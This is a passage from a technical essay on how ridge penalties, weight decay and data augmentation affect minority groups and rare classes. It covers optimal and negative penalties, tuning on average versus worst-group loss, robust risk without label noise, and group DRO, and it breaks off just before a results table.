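3. The least-squares estimate has a variance of $\sigma^2/(ns)$. Multiplying by the square of the shrinkage factor leaves $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\frac{s}{(s+\lambda)^2}$.

The expected squared error of the coefficient is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w-\theta)^2\big] = \left(\frac{\lambda}{s+\lambda}\right)^2\theta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{s}{(s+\lambda)^2}.$$

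Its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ has the same sign as $\lambda\theta^2 - \sigma^2/n$, so the error falls until $\lambda = \sigma^2/(n\theta^2)$ and rises from there. (By this formula, the doctor's penalty was the best one for her problem. It counts as 1 on this scale, because she added it to the sum of the squared errors and not to their average.)

The best penalty does not depend on $s$, so a rare feature and a common one with the same coefficient have the same best penalty. But any given penalty shrinks the rare feature's coefficient far more.

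In the example with 10 minority members among 1,000 people, the minority's own feature has $s = 0.01$ and the noise variance is 1. The error in that feature's coefficient adds directly to the minority's excess risk. Without a penalty, this error is 0.100 whatever the true coefficient is.

| True coefficient | Error, no penalty | Error, $\lambda = 0.011$ | Best $\lambda$ | Error, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
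| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

A penalty of 0.011 cuts the minority's coefficient by 53%. It cuts the coefficient of a feature that everyone has by about 1%, and if that coefficient is 1, its error rises from 0.0010 to 0.0011. A ridge penalty shrinks a coefficient most when the majority's predictions do not depend on it, so a penalty that triples the minority's error would barely change the majority's.

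The formula also implies that any penalty, however large, beats no penalty if the true coefficient is smaller than the standard error of its unpenalised estimate, $\sigma/\sqrt{ns}$, which is 0.32 here. A coefficient of 0.3 is just below this limit, so even deleting the feature, which gives an error of 0.09, would be better than estimating the coefficient without a penalty. If the coefficient is 1, well above the limit, only penalties below about 0.002 help.

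The case for a penalty weakens with more data. If the sample grows to 10,000 people with 100 in the minority, the standard error falls to 0.1, and a coefficient of 0.3 is now too large for the old penalty of 0.011 to help. Least squares has a mean squared error of 0.010, and keeping that penalty would raise it to 0.027.

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) proves a related result for models with more input features than examples. If the test inputs vary a lot in directions where the training inputs vary little, the error of ridge regression can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$. Principal component regression, which drops those directions, achieves $1/n$, provided that the true signal lies mainly in the directions it keeps. Similarly, dropping the minority's feature is the best choice if the feature is irrelevant but reduces accuracy if it matters.

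### When the best penalty is negative

In practice one penalty applies to many coefficients, and its best value can depend on the population the model is used on. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) works out the sign of the best penalty when the number of inputs $p$ and the number of examples $n$ are both large.

Their most reassuring result is for random isotropic signals, where the true coefficients are random, uncorrelated and equally variable, with mean zero. If the squared length of the coefficient vector averages $\alpha^2$, the best penalty under covariate shift is

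$$\lambda^* = \frac{p}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}.$$

This is the one-coefficient formula with the average squared coefficient, $\alpha^2/p$, in place of $\theta^2$. Its value is always positive and does not depend on the test population, so an analyst could tune the penalty on the training population and use the same value for a minority. But Patil and colleagues consider such signals unrealistic, and the result does not protect a minority whose distinctive coefficients are larger than the shared ones.

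For fixed coefficients, the best penalty under covariate shift is still never negative if there are fewer inputs than examples. With more inputs than examples it can be. The condition is simplest when the training inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. Let $\phi = p/n$, let $\Sigma_0$ be the covariance matrix of the test inputs and let $\bar v$ be their average variance. The best penalty is negative if

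$$\beta^\top\Sigma_0\,\beta \;>\; \bar v\left(\|\beta\|^2 + \Big(\frac{\phi}{\phi-1}\Big)^3\sigma^2\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the vector of true coefficients. The left side is the variance of the true signal in the test population. Without noise, the right side is what that variance would be if the test inputs varied equally in every direction. The test inputs therefore have to vary more than average along the true signal, by a margin that grows with the noise. With twice as many inputs as examples, a signal of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance along the signal must be more than 1.8 times the average.

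A negative penalty enlarges coefficients. Kim and Oh (2025) point out in *A Ridge Too Far* that the factor $s/(s+\lambda)$ exceeds 1 when $\lambda$ is below zero and is largest where $s$ is smallest. With $\lambda = -0.005$, the coefficient grows by 0.5% for a feature with $s = 1$ and doubles for a feature with $s = 0.01$.

This can help an overparameterised model because such a model shrinks its coefficients even without a penalty. As the penalty goes to zero, ridge regression settles on the shortest of the many coefficient vectors that fit the training data exactly. With uncorrelated inputs and $p = 2n$, that solution recovers on average only half of each true coefficient. A negative penalty undoes some of this shrinkage at the price of more variance, which is worthwhile if the new population magnifies the bias enough. With fewer inputs than examples, least squares has no such bias to undo.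 (In the overparameterised case, the fitted model comes from putting a negative $\lambda$ into the ridge formula, which works down to a certain limit. It no longer minimises the penalised loss.)

A negative adjustment can also correct a penalty that is already too strong. Kim and Oh prove that the best adjustment to a cautious baseline penalty can be negative when much of the signal lies in directions where the inputs vary little. In the example, when the minority's coefficient is 1, an analyst who starts with a penalty of 0.011 should subtract 0.010, which leaves the penalty positive.

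Patil and colleagues prove a separate result for changes in the relation between inputs and outcome, where a negative penalty can be best even with fewer inputs than examples. Suppose a second clinic uses a version of the doctor's drug that is twice as strong. Her estimated slope is then about half of what the clinic needs. A negative penalty enlarges the slope, which reduces the error by correcting for the difference between the two populations rather than for estimation error. If the clinic's version were half as strong, the same penalty would increase the error.

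Another experiment used ridge regression to predict a digit's value from an image of it handwritten. The best penalty fell from 1.03 with no digits removed from the test set to 0.00 with two removed and −0.48 with three. This experiment probably combines both kinds of change, because the linear model that best fits the remaining digits differs from the one that best fits all ten.

### Classes that lose when the average gains

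Regularisation also affects classes unevenly in image classifiers. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They varied the strength of random cropping, a form of data augmentation that uses randomly chosen parts of each photograph for training. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns. Each accuracy figure is an average over 20 networks, so an unlucky random seed cannot explain the losses.

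Weight decay, the neural-network version of a ridge penalty, also helped some classes and hurt others. For each class, Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a regulariser, either cropping or weight decay, raises accuracy. At the 95% level, they rejected this hypothesis for 4.5% of classes with cropping and 30.3% with weight decay. The results depended heavily on the network, with rejection rates of 0.1% and 78.8% for the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. Harm could also carry over to a new task. When they reused ResNet-50's learned features to identify plants and animals, cropping during the original training lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

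The best single cropping strength gave an average accuracy of 77.3%. Using the best strength for each class would have raised the average to 79.4%. Choosing one strength by average accuracy therefore gives many classes a strength that is not the best for them, even though ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of this harm comes from the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label even when several are correct, and has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". On the 50 classes that cropping hurt most, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points with the original labels, but by only 1 point when any correct label counted. Under the second scoring, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy for barn spiders.

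Some real mistakes remain. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label photographs of wheels as cars. Balestriero and colleagues had stopped cropping the classes that lost accuracy, which failed because the mistakes come from cropping other classes, in this example cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the classes that the network had begun to predict too often. The table gives accuracy in percent from their experiments.

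| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 |
| Mild for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 |
| None for the classes that lose accuracy | 76.1 | 43.0 |
| Milder for 50 classes predicted too often | 76.7 | 56.3 |

Cropping harms classes by changing the training examples, so these results do not confirm the ridge calculation. They are also mostly not about small groups. Class size may still matter, since 21% of the 104 classes with fewer training photographs than the rest were among the most affected, compared with at most 10% of all classes.

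Language models give a closer parallel to the ridge calculation, because some words are far rarer than others. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay. They compared the usual average loss with a balanced loss that counts every token (a word or part of a word) equally, however rare it is. As weight decay rose from 0 to 1, the average loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068, while the balanced loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. As with the minority's feature, the penalty mostly affected what was rare, and the average loss changed little. However, these losses were measured on the training text, where a penalty normally raises the loss, so they show where the fit worsened but not whether predictions for rare tokens get worse on new text. Weight decay can also help a minority. *On Feature Learning in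 the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about five points.

### Tuning on the average

An analyst who does not know the noise or the true coefficients usually tries several penalties and keeps the one with the lowest loss on a validation set. If that loss is averaged over everyone, the chosen penalty can be very bad for a minority.

Suppose the 1,000 people have 100 features in common, each with an average square of 1 in both groups and a true coefficient of 0.05. The 10 minority members also share one feature that the majority lacks, with a coefficient of 1. All the features are orthogonal.

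| Penalty | Average excess risk | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 0.001 (best for the minority) | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.191 |
| 0.39 (best on average) | 0.081 | 0.071 | 1.022 |

The ridge penalty with the lowest average loss cuts average excess risk by a fifth but multiplies the minority's excess risk by five. This penalty is large because the 100 weak coefficients that everyone shares benefit from strong shrinkage, but it also shrinks the coefficient on the minority's feature almost to zero.

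An equation from Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, shows how little the minority's coefficient influences this choice. In the notation used here, the best penalty for average loss satisfies

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_j a_j\,\theta_j^2}, \qquad a_j = \frac{s_j^2}{(s_j+\lambda)^3}.$$

This is the one-coefficient formula with a weighted average of the squared coefficients. At $\lambda = 0.39$, the shared features together have about 24,000 times the weight of the minority's feature. For the minority's loss, $s_j^2$ becomes $s_j t_j$, where $t_j$ is the average square of feature $j$ within the minority. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the minority's feature then has about 75 times the weight of all the shared features combined.

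Timmermans and Alvarez also found that the error curve occasionally has more than one minimum. In this example, the average loss has a shallow minimum at a penalty near 0.003 and a deeper one at 0.39. A search that stopped at the shallow minimum would give a slightly higher average loss but a far better result for the minority.

Separate penalties would remove the conflict. With a penalty of 0.4 on the shared coefficients and 0.001 on the minority's, the excess risk is 0.071 for the majority and 0.162 for the minority, lower than any single penalty can achieve. *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) describes the best penalty of this kind when the distribution of the true coefficients is known, but leaves open how to construct a good one from the training data alone. That is hard for a minority because the penalty should depend on the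 coefficient that we can estimate least accurately from the data.

The same conflict appears in the benchmarks. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that tuning for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy sharply lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, even with training methods that aim to protect the worst group.

### Tuning on the worst group

Tuning on the worst group's loss targets the right quantity, but a small group gives a noisy estimate of it. Suppose two penalties lead to coefficients that differ by $d$ on the minority's feature, and one of the coefficients is exactly right. On new minority members, the wrong coefficient has a higher expected loss by $d^2$, while the difference in loss for a single person has a standard deviation of $2d\sigma$. With $m$ minority members in the validation set and normally distributed noise, the wrong coefficient has the lower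 validation loss with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt m}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A penalty of 0.011 shrinks a coefficient of 1 by 0.53. With 10 minority members in the validation set, that harmful penalty looks better than no penalty about 20% of the time. With 50 members the figure is 3%. If the coefficients differ by only 0.1, ten people are little better than a coin toss at telling them apart, but a wrong choice then costs only 0.01.

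Trying more settings makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a validation set with only two minority examples, where a wide search may select a model that gets both right by chance. A model that guesses between two labels gets both examples right a quarter of the time, and among 20 such models guessing independently, at least one almost certainly will.

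With little data, tuning on average loss can even be better for the worst group. In simulations with 260 training points, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning on worst-group loss sometimes produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning on average loss did. It recommends tuning on the loss that matters when there is enough validation data, and considering average loss when there is not. This is consistent with the Waterbirds and CelebA results, because worst-group loss can be a useful criterion despite its noise if average loss leads to a very bad choice, as it does in the example with 100 shared features.

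One compromise between the two is to tune on the average accuracy of the three worst groups. In *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), this gave higher worst-group test accuracy than tuning on the single worst group when there were many groups. If the validation data have no group labels, the lowest accuracy of any class can be used instead. In *Change is Hard* (2023), this was the best of the available criteria on 10 of 12 datasets, and worst-group accuracy was on average 2.4% lower than with selection that used the group labels.

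Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, suggest balancing overall validation error against the gap between groups. They compare the gap under one shared ridge model with the gap under separate models for each group. In their examples with two groups of equal size, weakening the penalty generally widened the shared model's gap relative to that of the separate models when the shared model was overparameterised, and narrowed it when the shared model had fewer parameters than examples. A smaller gap does not always help the worst group, since a penalty can close the gap by making predictions worse for everyone.

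An analyst who knows how the inputs are distributed in the new population can also weight each validation example by its density ratio. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) explains that ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift and that this weighting corrects the bias. However, it increases variance, as it does in training. If 10 of 1,000 validation examples come from a minority that will make up half of the new population, the effective sample size is only 40. A validation set of 100 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from a 1% minority, in which case weighting cannot help.

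These errors can be biased in one direction. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) found that, when the training sample was selected unevenly, weighted validation chose too large a penalty on most datasets. Too large a penalty harms a minority with a strong distinctive signal. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) instead scores the candidate penalties on unlabelled examples from the new population, using a model's predictions in place of the missing labels. Its guarantees require the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. If that relation changes, the predicted labels can be systematically wrong and lead to the wrong choice of penalty.

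## Why regularisation can help even when the labels have no noise

The best ridge penalty for a single coefficient is $\sigma^2/(n\theta^2)$, which is zero when the labels have no noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves that a ridge penalty can still lower the robust risk of linear models with more inputs than training examples, even when every label is correct. The argument about variance still applies in the paper's regression model, because the error that the penalty reduces is variance due to which examples happen to be in the training set.

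### Why a penalty looked redundant

Large neural networks often predict well even when they fit noisy training data exactly, which statisticians have traditionally warned against. Theorists call this phenomenon benign overfitting. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), the best-understood case is linear regression with the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data. If the inputs vary slightly in very many directions, those directions have much the same effect as a penalty. Variance also tends to fall as a model grows beyond the smallest size that can fit the training data exactly. Several theorists concluded that an explicit penalty is redundant or even harmful in very large models.

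Donhauser and colleagues object that this evidence concerns the average risk (which they call the standard risk), and that this average can hide errors that matter elsewhere. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) describes one way this happens. Replacing one training example can noticeably change an interpolating model, mostly in directions that contribute little to its average error.

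### Error along the signal and orthogonal to it

In the regression model of Donhauser and colleagues, the outcome is exactly $y = x^\top w^*$. The $d$ inputs are independent, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and the true coefficient vector $w^*$ has length 1. Their robust risk allows someone to change each person's inputs by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$, provided that the true answer stays the same:

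$$R_\epsilon(\hat w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;\delta^\top w^*=0}\big((x+\delta)^\top\hat w - x^\top w^*\big)^2\Big].$$

The condition $\delta^\top w^*=0$ means that the change $\delta$ is orthogonal to the true coefficients $w^*$, so it would not affect a perfect model's predictions. For example, if a patient's response depends only on the dose of a drug, but the model also takes the patient's height as an input, the condition allows changes in height but not in dose.

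The fitted vector $\hat w$ has a part along $w^*$ and a part orthogonal to it. Let $a$ be the distance between the first part and $w^*$, and let $b$ be the length of the second part. The standard risk is $a^2+b^2$. The robust risk follows in three steps:

1. Before any change, the prediction error for a person is $x^\top(\hat w-w^*)$. Across people it has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $a^2+b^2$.
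2. A permitted change affects the prediction only through the orthogonal part, by at most $\epsilon b$. The worst change pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so the squared error becomes $\big(|x^\top(\hat w-w^*)|+\epsilon b\big)^2$.
3. Expanding the square and averaging over people, with $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ as the average absolute error, gives
$$R_\epsilon = a^2 + (1+\epsilon^2)\,b^2 + \epsilon\, b\,\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}\,(a^2+b^2)}.$$

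The standard risk weights the two errors equally. The robust risk gives the orthogonal error an extra weight of $\epsilon^2$ and adds a cross term that is zero when $b=0$. A penalty that reduces $b$ can therefore be worthwhile even if it increases $a$ by more.

### The effect of a small penalty

The main regression theorem of Donhauser and colleagues gives both errors in the limit where $d$ and $n$ grow with a fixed ratio $\gamma=d/n$. Without noise it reduces to a single function of the penalty:

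$$q(\lambda) = \frac{\gamma-1-\lambda+\sqrt{(1-\gamma+\lambda)^2+4\gamma\lambda}}{2\gamma}, \qquad a = q, \qquad a^2+b^2 = q-\lambda\, q'(\lambda).$$

In simulations with 1,000 examples, the risks were close to these limits. With twice as many inputs as examples and $\epsilon=0.4$, the formulas give:

| Penalty | Squared error along the signal, $a^2$ | Squared orthogonal error, $b^2$ | Standard risk | Robust risk |
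|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |

The penalty raises the standard risk by 0.017 and lowers the robust risk by 0.020. The improvement in robust risk is small even though a penalty of 0.2 is close to the best for it. The improvement is much larger when the labels are noisy. With a noise variance of 0.2, the same penalty lowers the robust risk from 1.130 to 0.958 and also lowers the standard risk.

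Donhauser and colleagues find that the best penalty grows with the number of inputs per example. With eight inputs per example, the formulas give a robust risk of 1.090 without a penalty and 0.999 with the best one. A model that always predicts zero has a robust risk of exactly 1, so almost all of the gain at this ratio comes from shrinking the model's predictions close to zero.

Even with two inputs per example, the penalty works mainly by shrinking the coefficients and hardly changes their direction. It reduces both the part along the signal and the orthogonal part from 0.50 to 0.43. Multiplying every coefficient of the unpenalised model by 0.75 would give a robust risk of 0.728, lower than any ridge penalty achieves here.

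### Variance without noisy labels

The orthogonal error can arise even when every label is right, as a training set with one patient shows. The patient takes one unit of the drug, is one unit taller than average and has a response of 1. Any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit this patient exactly, and the shortest such vector is $(0.5,\,0.5)$. If the patient had been one unit shorter than average, with the same dose and response, the fitted vector would have been $(0.5,\,-0.5)$.

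If both kinds of patient are equally likely, the fitted vectors average $(0.5,\,0)$. The coefficient on dose is always too small, which is bias. The coefficient on height is too high with one kind of patient and too low with the other, but it averages to its true value of zero, so its error is entirely variance. A ridge penalty of 0.5 shrinks both coefficients to an absolute value of 0.4, which raises the squared bias from 0.25 to 0.36 and lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.16.

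The same reasoning applies to the full regression model. Suppose each person in the training set is replaced by a mirror image with the same component along $w^*$ and the opposite component in every orthogonal direction. The outcomes do not change, and the mirrored training set is exactly as likely as the original. Ridge regression on the mirrored data gives an estimate with the same component along $w^*$ and the opposite orthogonal component. The orthogonal component therefore averages to zero over many training sets, so $b^2$ is estimator variance. The component along $w^*$ converges to a fixed value in the limit, so $a^2$ is squared bias. In the table, the penalty reduces variance by 0.062 and increases squared bias by 0.080, and the robust risk falls because it weights variance more heavily.

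Donhauser and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which is an inference from the symmetry of their model. In their proof, they call all the error that remains without label noise "bias". This is one of two common conventions that Adlam and Pennington (2020) describe in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*. It counts only the label-noise part of estimator variance as variance, so the error on height is called bias, but the calculation is the same under either convention.

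Adlam and Pennington also show that variance without label noise occurs in models other than linear regression. They study a simple network whose first layer has random, fixed weights. Near the size at which the network can just interpolate the training data, its variance can grow without limit even if all the labels are correct. This growth comes from an interaction between the choice of training examples and the random weights, and averaging over either one removes it.

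The mirror argument fails if an irrelevant input is correlated with a relevant one, as the background is with the bird in Waterbirds. Suppose that in the training population the patients who take one unit are always one unit taller than average. Every training set then gives the coefficients $(0.5,\,0.5)$, so the error in the height coefficient is entirely bias. For a new patient who takes one unit but is one unit shorter than average, the model predicts a response of 0 when the truth is 1. With a penalty of 0.5 the coefficients are $(0.4,\,0.4)$, and the prediction for this rare patient is still 0, while the prediction for the common patients who take one unit falls from the correct value of 1 to 0.8.

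### From changed inputs to changed populations

Donhauser and colleagues mention minority groups only as motivation, and the theorems in their paper are about changes to individual inputs. The theorems are relevant to covariate shift because, if the mean of the inputs moves by at most $\epsilon$ in a direction orthogonal to $w^*$, the expected loss is no higher than the robust risk. The robust risk can be higher because it allows a different worst-case change for each input, whereas a shift in the mean moves all inputs in the same way.

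The penalty of 0.2, which protects against separate changes to each person, is too strong for a shift in the mean of the same size. When the shift is common to everyone, the cross term averages out and the worst expected loss is $a^2+(1+\epsilon^2)b^2$. For the example in the table, this loss is 0.540 without a penalty and 0.547 with a penalty of 0.2. The best penalty for the common shift is about 0.045, which lowers the loss only to 0.538.

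Even 0.540 assumes that the population moves in the direction where this fitted model is most sensitive. A real clinic's patients differ from the training population in ways unrelated to one model's chance errors. If the direction is fixed before training, a shift of length 0.4 has almost no effect in a model with many inputs, because the orthogonal error is spread over all of them. A larger shift, in which every irrelevant input moves by one standard deviation, does have an effect. The expected loss is then $a^2+2b^2$, and a penalty of 0.2 lowers it from 0.750 to 0.705.

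If the variance of a population's inputs instead doubles in the direction of the signal $w^*$ and stays the same elsewhere, the expected loss is $2a^2+b^2$. The same penalty then raises the loss from 0.750 to 0.847, and the best penalty is negative by the condition of Patil and colleagues. They also show that when the signal has no preferred direction and the labels have no noise, the best penalty is zero for any test population. Without label noise, regularisation therefore helps only when the shift is mostly in directions unrelated to the signal. A penalty can help a group that differs from the majority in irrelevant measurements, but it can harm one that differs in the measurements that determine the outcome.

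### Classification and sparse coefficients

In classification, only the sign of $x^\top\hat w$ matters, so shrinking all the coefficients by the same factor changes no decisions. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) shows that a change to the input of length at most $\epsilon$ can flip a linear classifier's decision while preserving the true answer exactly when $\epsilon b \geq |x^\top\hat w|$. If the two regression models in the table were used as classifiers, such a change of length 0.4 could flip about 22% of decisions with or without the penalty.

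Donhauser and colleagues nevertheless find that regularisation helps in classification. Each input may now change by up to $\epsilon$, and the label depends only on the sign of the first input. They instead fit a logistic regression by adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each training example. With 1,000 examples, 8,000 inputs and $\epsilon=0.1$, the data are easy to interpolate even after the worst changes. Reducing the ridge penalty well beyond the point where robust training accuracy became perfect substantially increased both the standard and the robust risk. Stopping the training early gave a similar advantage over training to convergence.

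Ordinary adversarial training can introduce label noise. Changing the first input by 0.1 can reverse its sign for about 8% of examples, which makes their labels wrong. To rule out this noise as the reason a penalty helps, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the experiment but changed only the other inputs during training. The robust risks were similar, and a penalty still helped. This version of training requires knowing which input matters, so it is a diagnostic test rather than a usable method.

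They attribute this to the penalty making the coefficients sparser, so that fewer of them are far from zero. When every input can change by $\epsilon$, the irrelevant inputs can move the score by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of their absolute coefficients. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a vector of irrelevant coefficients with Euclidean length 1 can move the score by 0.1 if it lies on a single input. If it is spread evenly over 100 inputs, each coefficient is 0.1, their sum is 10, and the score can move by 1.

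As the penalty goes to zero, training picks the classifier that maximises the smallest margin, where an example's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. With so many inputs, the training examples are nearly orthogonal, and raising every margin requires small coefficients on many irrelevant inputs. A strong penalty makes training depend on the average margin instead, which a sparse classifier can keep high. Donhauser and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, supported by simulations in which sparser classifiers had lower robust risk. The mirror argument applies here too, so each irrelevant coefficient averages to zero over training sets.

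Wrong labels can have a similar effect. When Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough of the training labels, the unpenalised classifier could no longer fit them all, so it stopped maximising the smallest margin and its robust risk was lower than with perfect labels. A well-chosen penalty gave a lower robust risk at every noise level, so this isn't a reason to corrupt labels.

The benefit of regularisation also depends on how the model is trained. With ordinary logistic regression, the robust risk reached its maximum once there were more inputs than examples, and no penalty improved it. With adversarial training against changes of limited total length, a penalty made almost no difference. Donhauser and colleagues had expected this second result because such training mainly rescales the coefficients.

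### Robust overfitting in neural networks

Neural networks show the same pattern during adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named it robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the error on adversarially changed test images fell sharply when they first reduced the learning rate, then rose for the rest of training. Early stopping lowered this error from 31.1% to 28.4% for one type of attack. For another type, plain adversarial training with early stopping had an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% of a more elaborate method.

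Donhauser and colleagues tested whether noisy labels were responsible by training small networks to distinguish handwritten ones from threes. They first removed every image that at least one of three networks needed more than 100 passes through the data to fit, since such images might be ambiguous or mislabelled. Networks trained on 2,000 of the remaining images still lost robust accuracy between their best point and the end of training. The best point was chosen using the test images, so chance accounts for some of the gap. Some noise may also have remained after the difficult images were removed.

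It is not yet known whether the linear theory explains robust overfitting in large networks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is worse when larger changes to the images are allowed. This is consistent with a robust risk that gives orthogonal errors more weight as $\epsilon$ grows, but other theories could also explain it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes robust overfitting to memorised noise, which moves the affected test images closer to the decision boundary, although they are still classified correctly when unaltered. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes it to the objective of adversarial training, and reports that a reformulated objective eliminated robust overfitting in its experiments.

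A model that interpolates its training data can still be robust. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal robust risk if the permitted changes to the inputs are moderate. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a two-layer transformer, provided the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the size of the changes.

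### How much of the damage comes from label noise

The largest failures of interpolating models in this literature involve noisy labels. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) calls the effect found by Donhauser and colleagues mild. Without noise, the shortest interpolating vector is a projection of the true one, so it is never longer, and a change in the inputs can move its predictions only by a bounded amount. In the example with two inputs per training example, its squared length is 0.5, half that of the true vector. With enough noise, the outcome can be far worse. Hao and Zhang prove that in the benign overfitting setting, the standard risk goes to zero as the sample grows, while the risk under small adversarial changes goes to infinity. Under further conditions, no ridge penalty makes both risks small.

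These results are about one particular interpolating model, and another might be more robust. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a limit for every method that interpolates, on the assumption that the true relation is a smooth curve. Compared with the best unrestricted method, an interpolating method has an additional error of the order of

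$$\int \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\,:\,\|x_i-x\|\le\epsilon}\xi_i^2\Big]\,dx,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the label noise of training example $i$. The reason is that an interpolating curve passes through every noisy training point, and an adversary can move a new person onto the worst one within reach. More data can make this worse, because more training points come within reach. If the labels have no noise, the additional error is zero. The bound therefore extends the case against interpolation to many more models, but only for noisy data.

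Early stopping avoids this problem in at least one theoretical model. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies very wide networks, which behave like kernel regression during training. With early stopping, their adversarial risk, meaning their error under adversarial changes, falls at the best possible rate as the data grow. If training continues until the network overfits, this risk diverges.

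## Experiments on regularisation and worst-group accuracy

For ridge regression, a formula gives the variance that a penalty removes and the bias it adds. Nobody has such a formula for large networks trained on photographs and text, so the fourth premise needs experimental evidence there. In the best-known experiments, regularisation raised worst-group accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, but only when combined with group DRO.

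### How group DRO trains a network

Group DRO looks for the model with the lowest training loss in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues write this objective with a weight $q_g$ for each group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g\,\hat R_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1,$$

where $\hat R_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss in group $g$. The maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. An earlier algorithm did this literally, training at each step on whichever group had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm shifts the weights gradually. Each step has three parts:

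1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with every group equally likely, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example, multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights move.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to $q_g$:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta).$$

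Suppose there are four groups, each with a weight of 0.25, and $\eta_q = 0.1$. An example with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight to 0.29 and lowers the others to 0.24. If a group's losses stay high, the steps taken on its examples therefore keep growing. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

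Both updates depend only on the training loss. If a network fits every training example perfectly, the loss is zero in every group, so the average and worst-group losses are both minimised, and ERM and group DRO have the same solutions. In the algorithm, a loss of zero multiplies the group's weight by $e^0 = 1$ and has a gradient of zero, so neither the group weights nor the model change. In practice, the usual classification loss approaches zero without reaching it, so the updates become tiny. Even so, the network may still make many mistakes on new members of a small group.

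### Standard training, strong penalties and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on photographs from Waterbirds and CelebA and sentences from MultiNLI. They started with models already trained on other data, using ResNet-50 for the photographs and BERT, a language model, for the sentences. In standard training, they made 300 passes through Waterbirds, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI. For the strong penalty, they raised the multiplier on the squared size of the weights from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they made only one pass through each photograph dataset and three through MultiNLI.

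The table gives the accuracy of the worst group, in percent.

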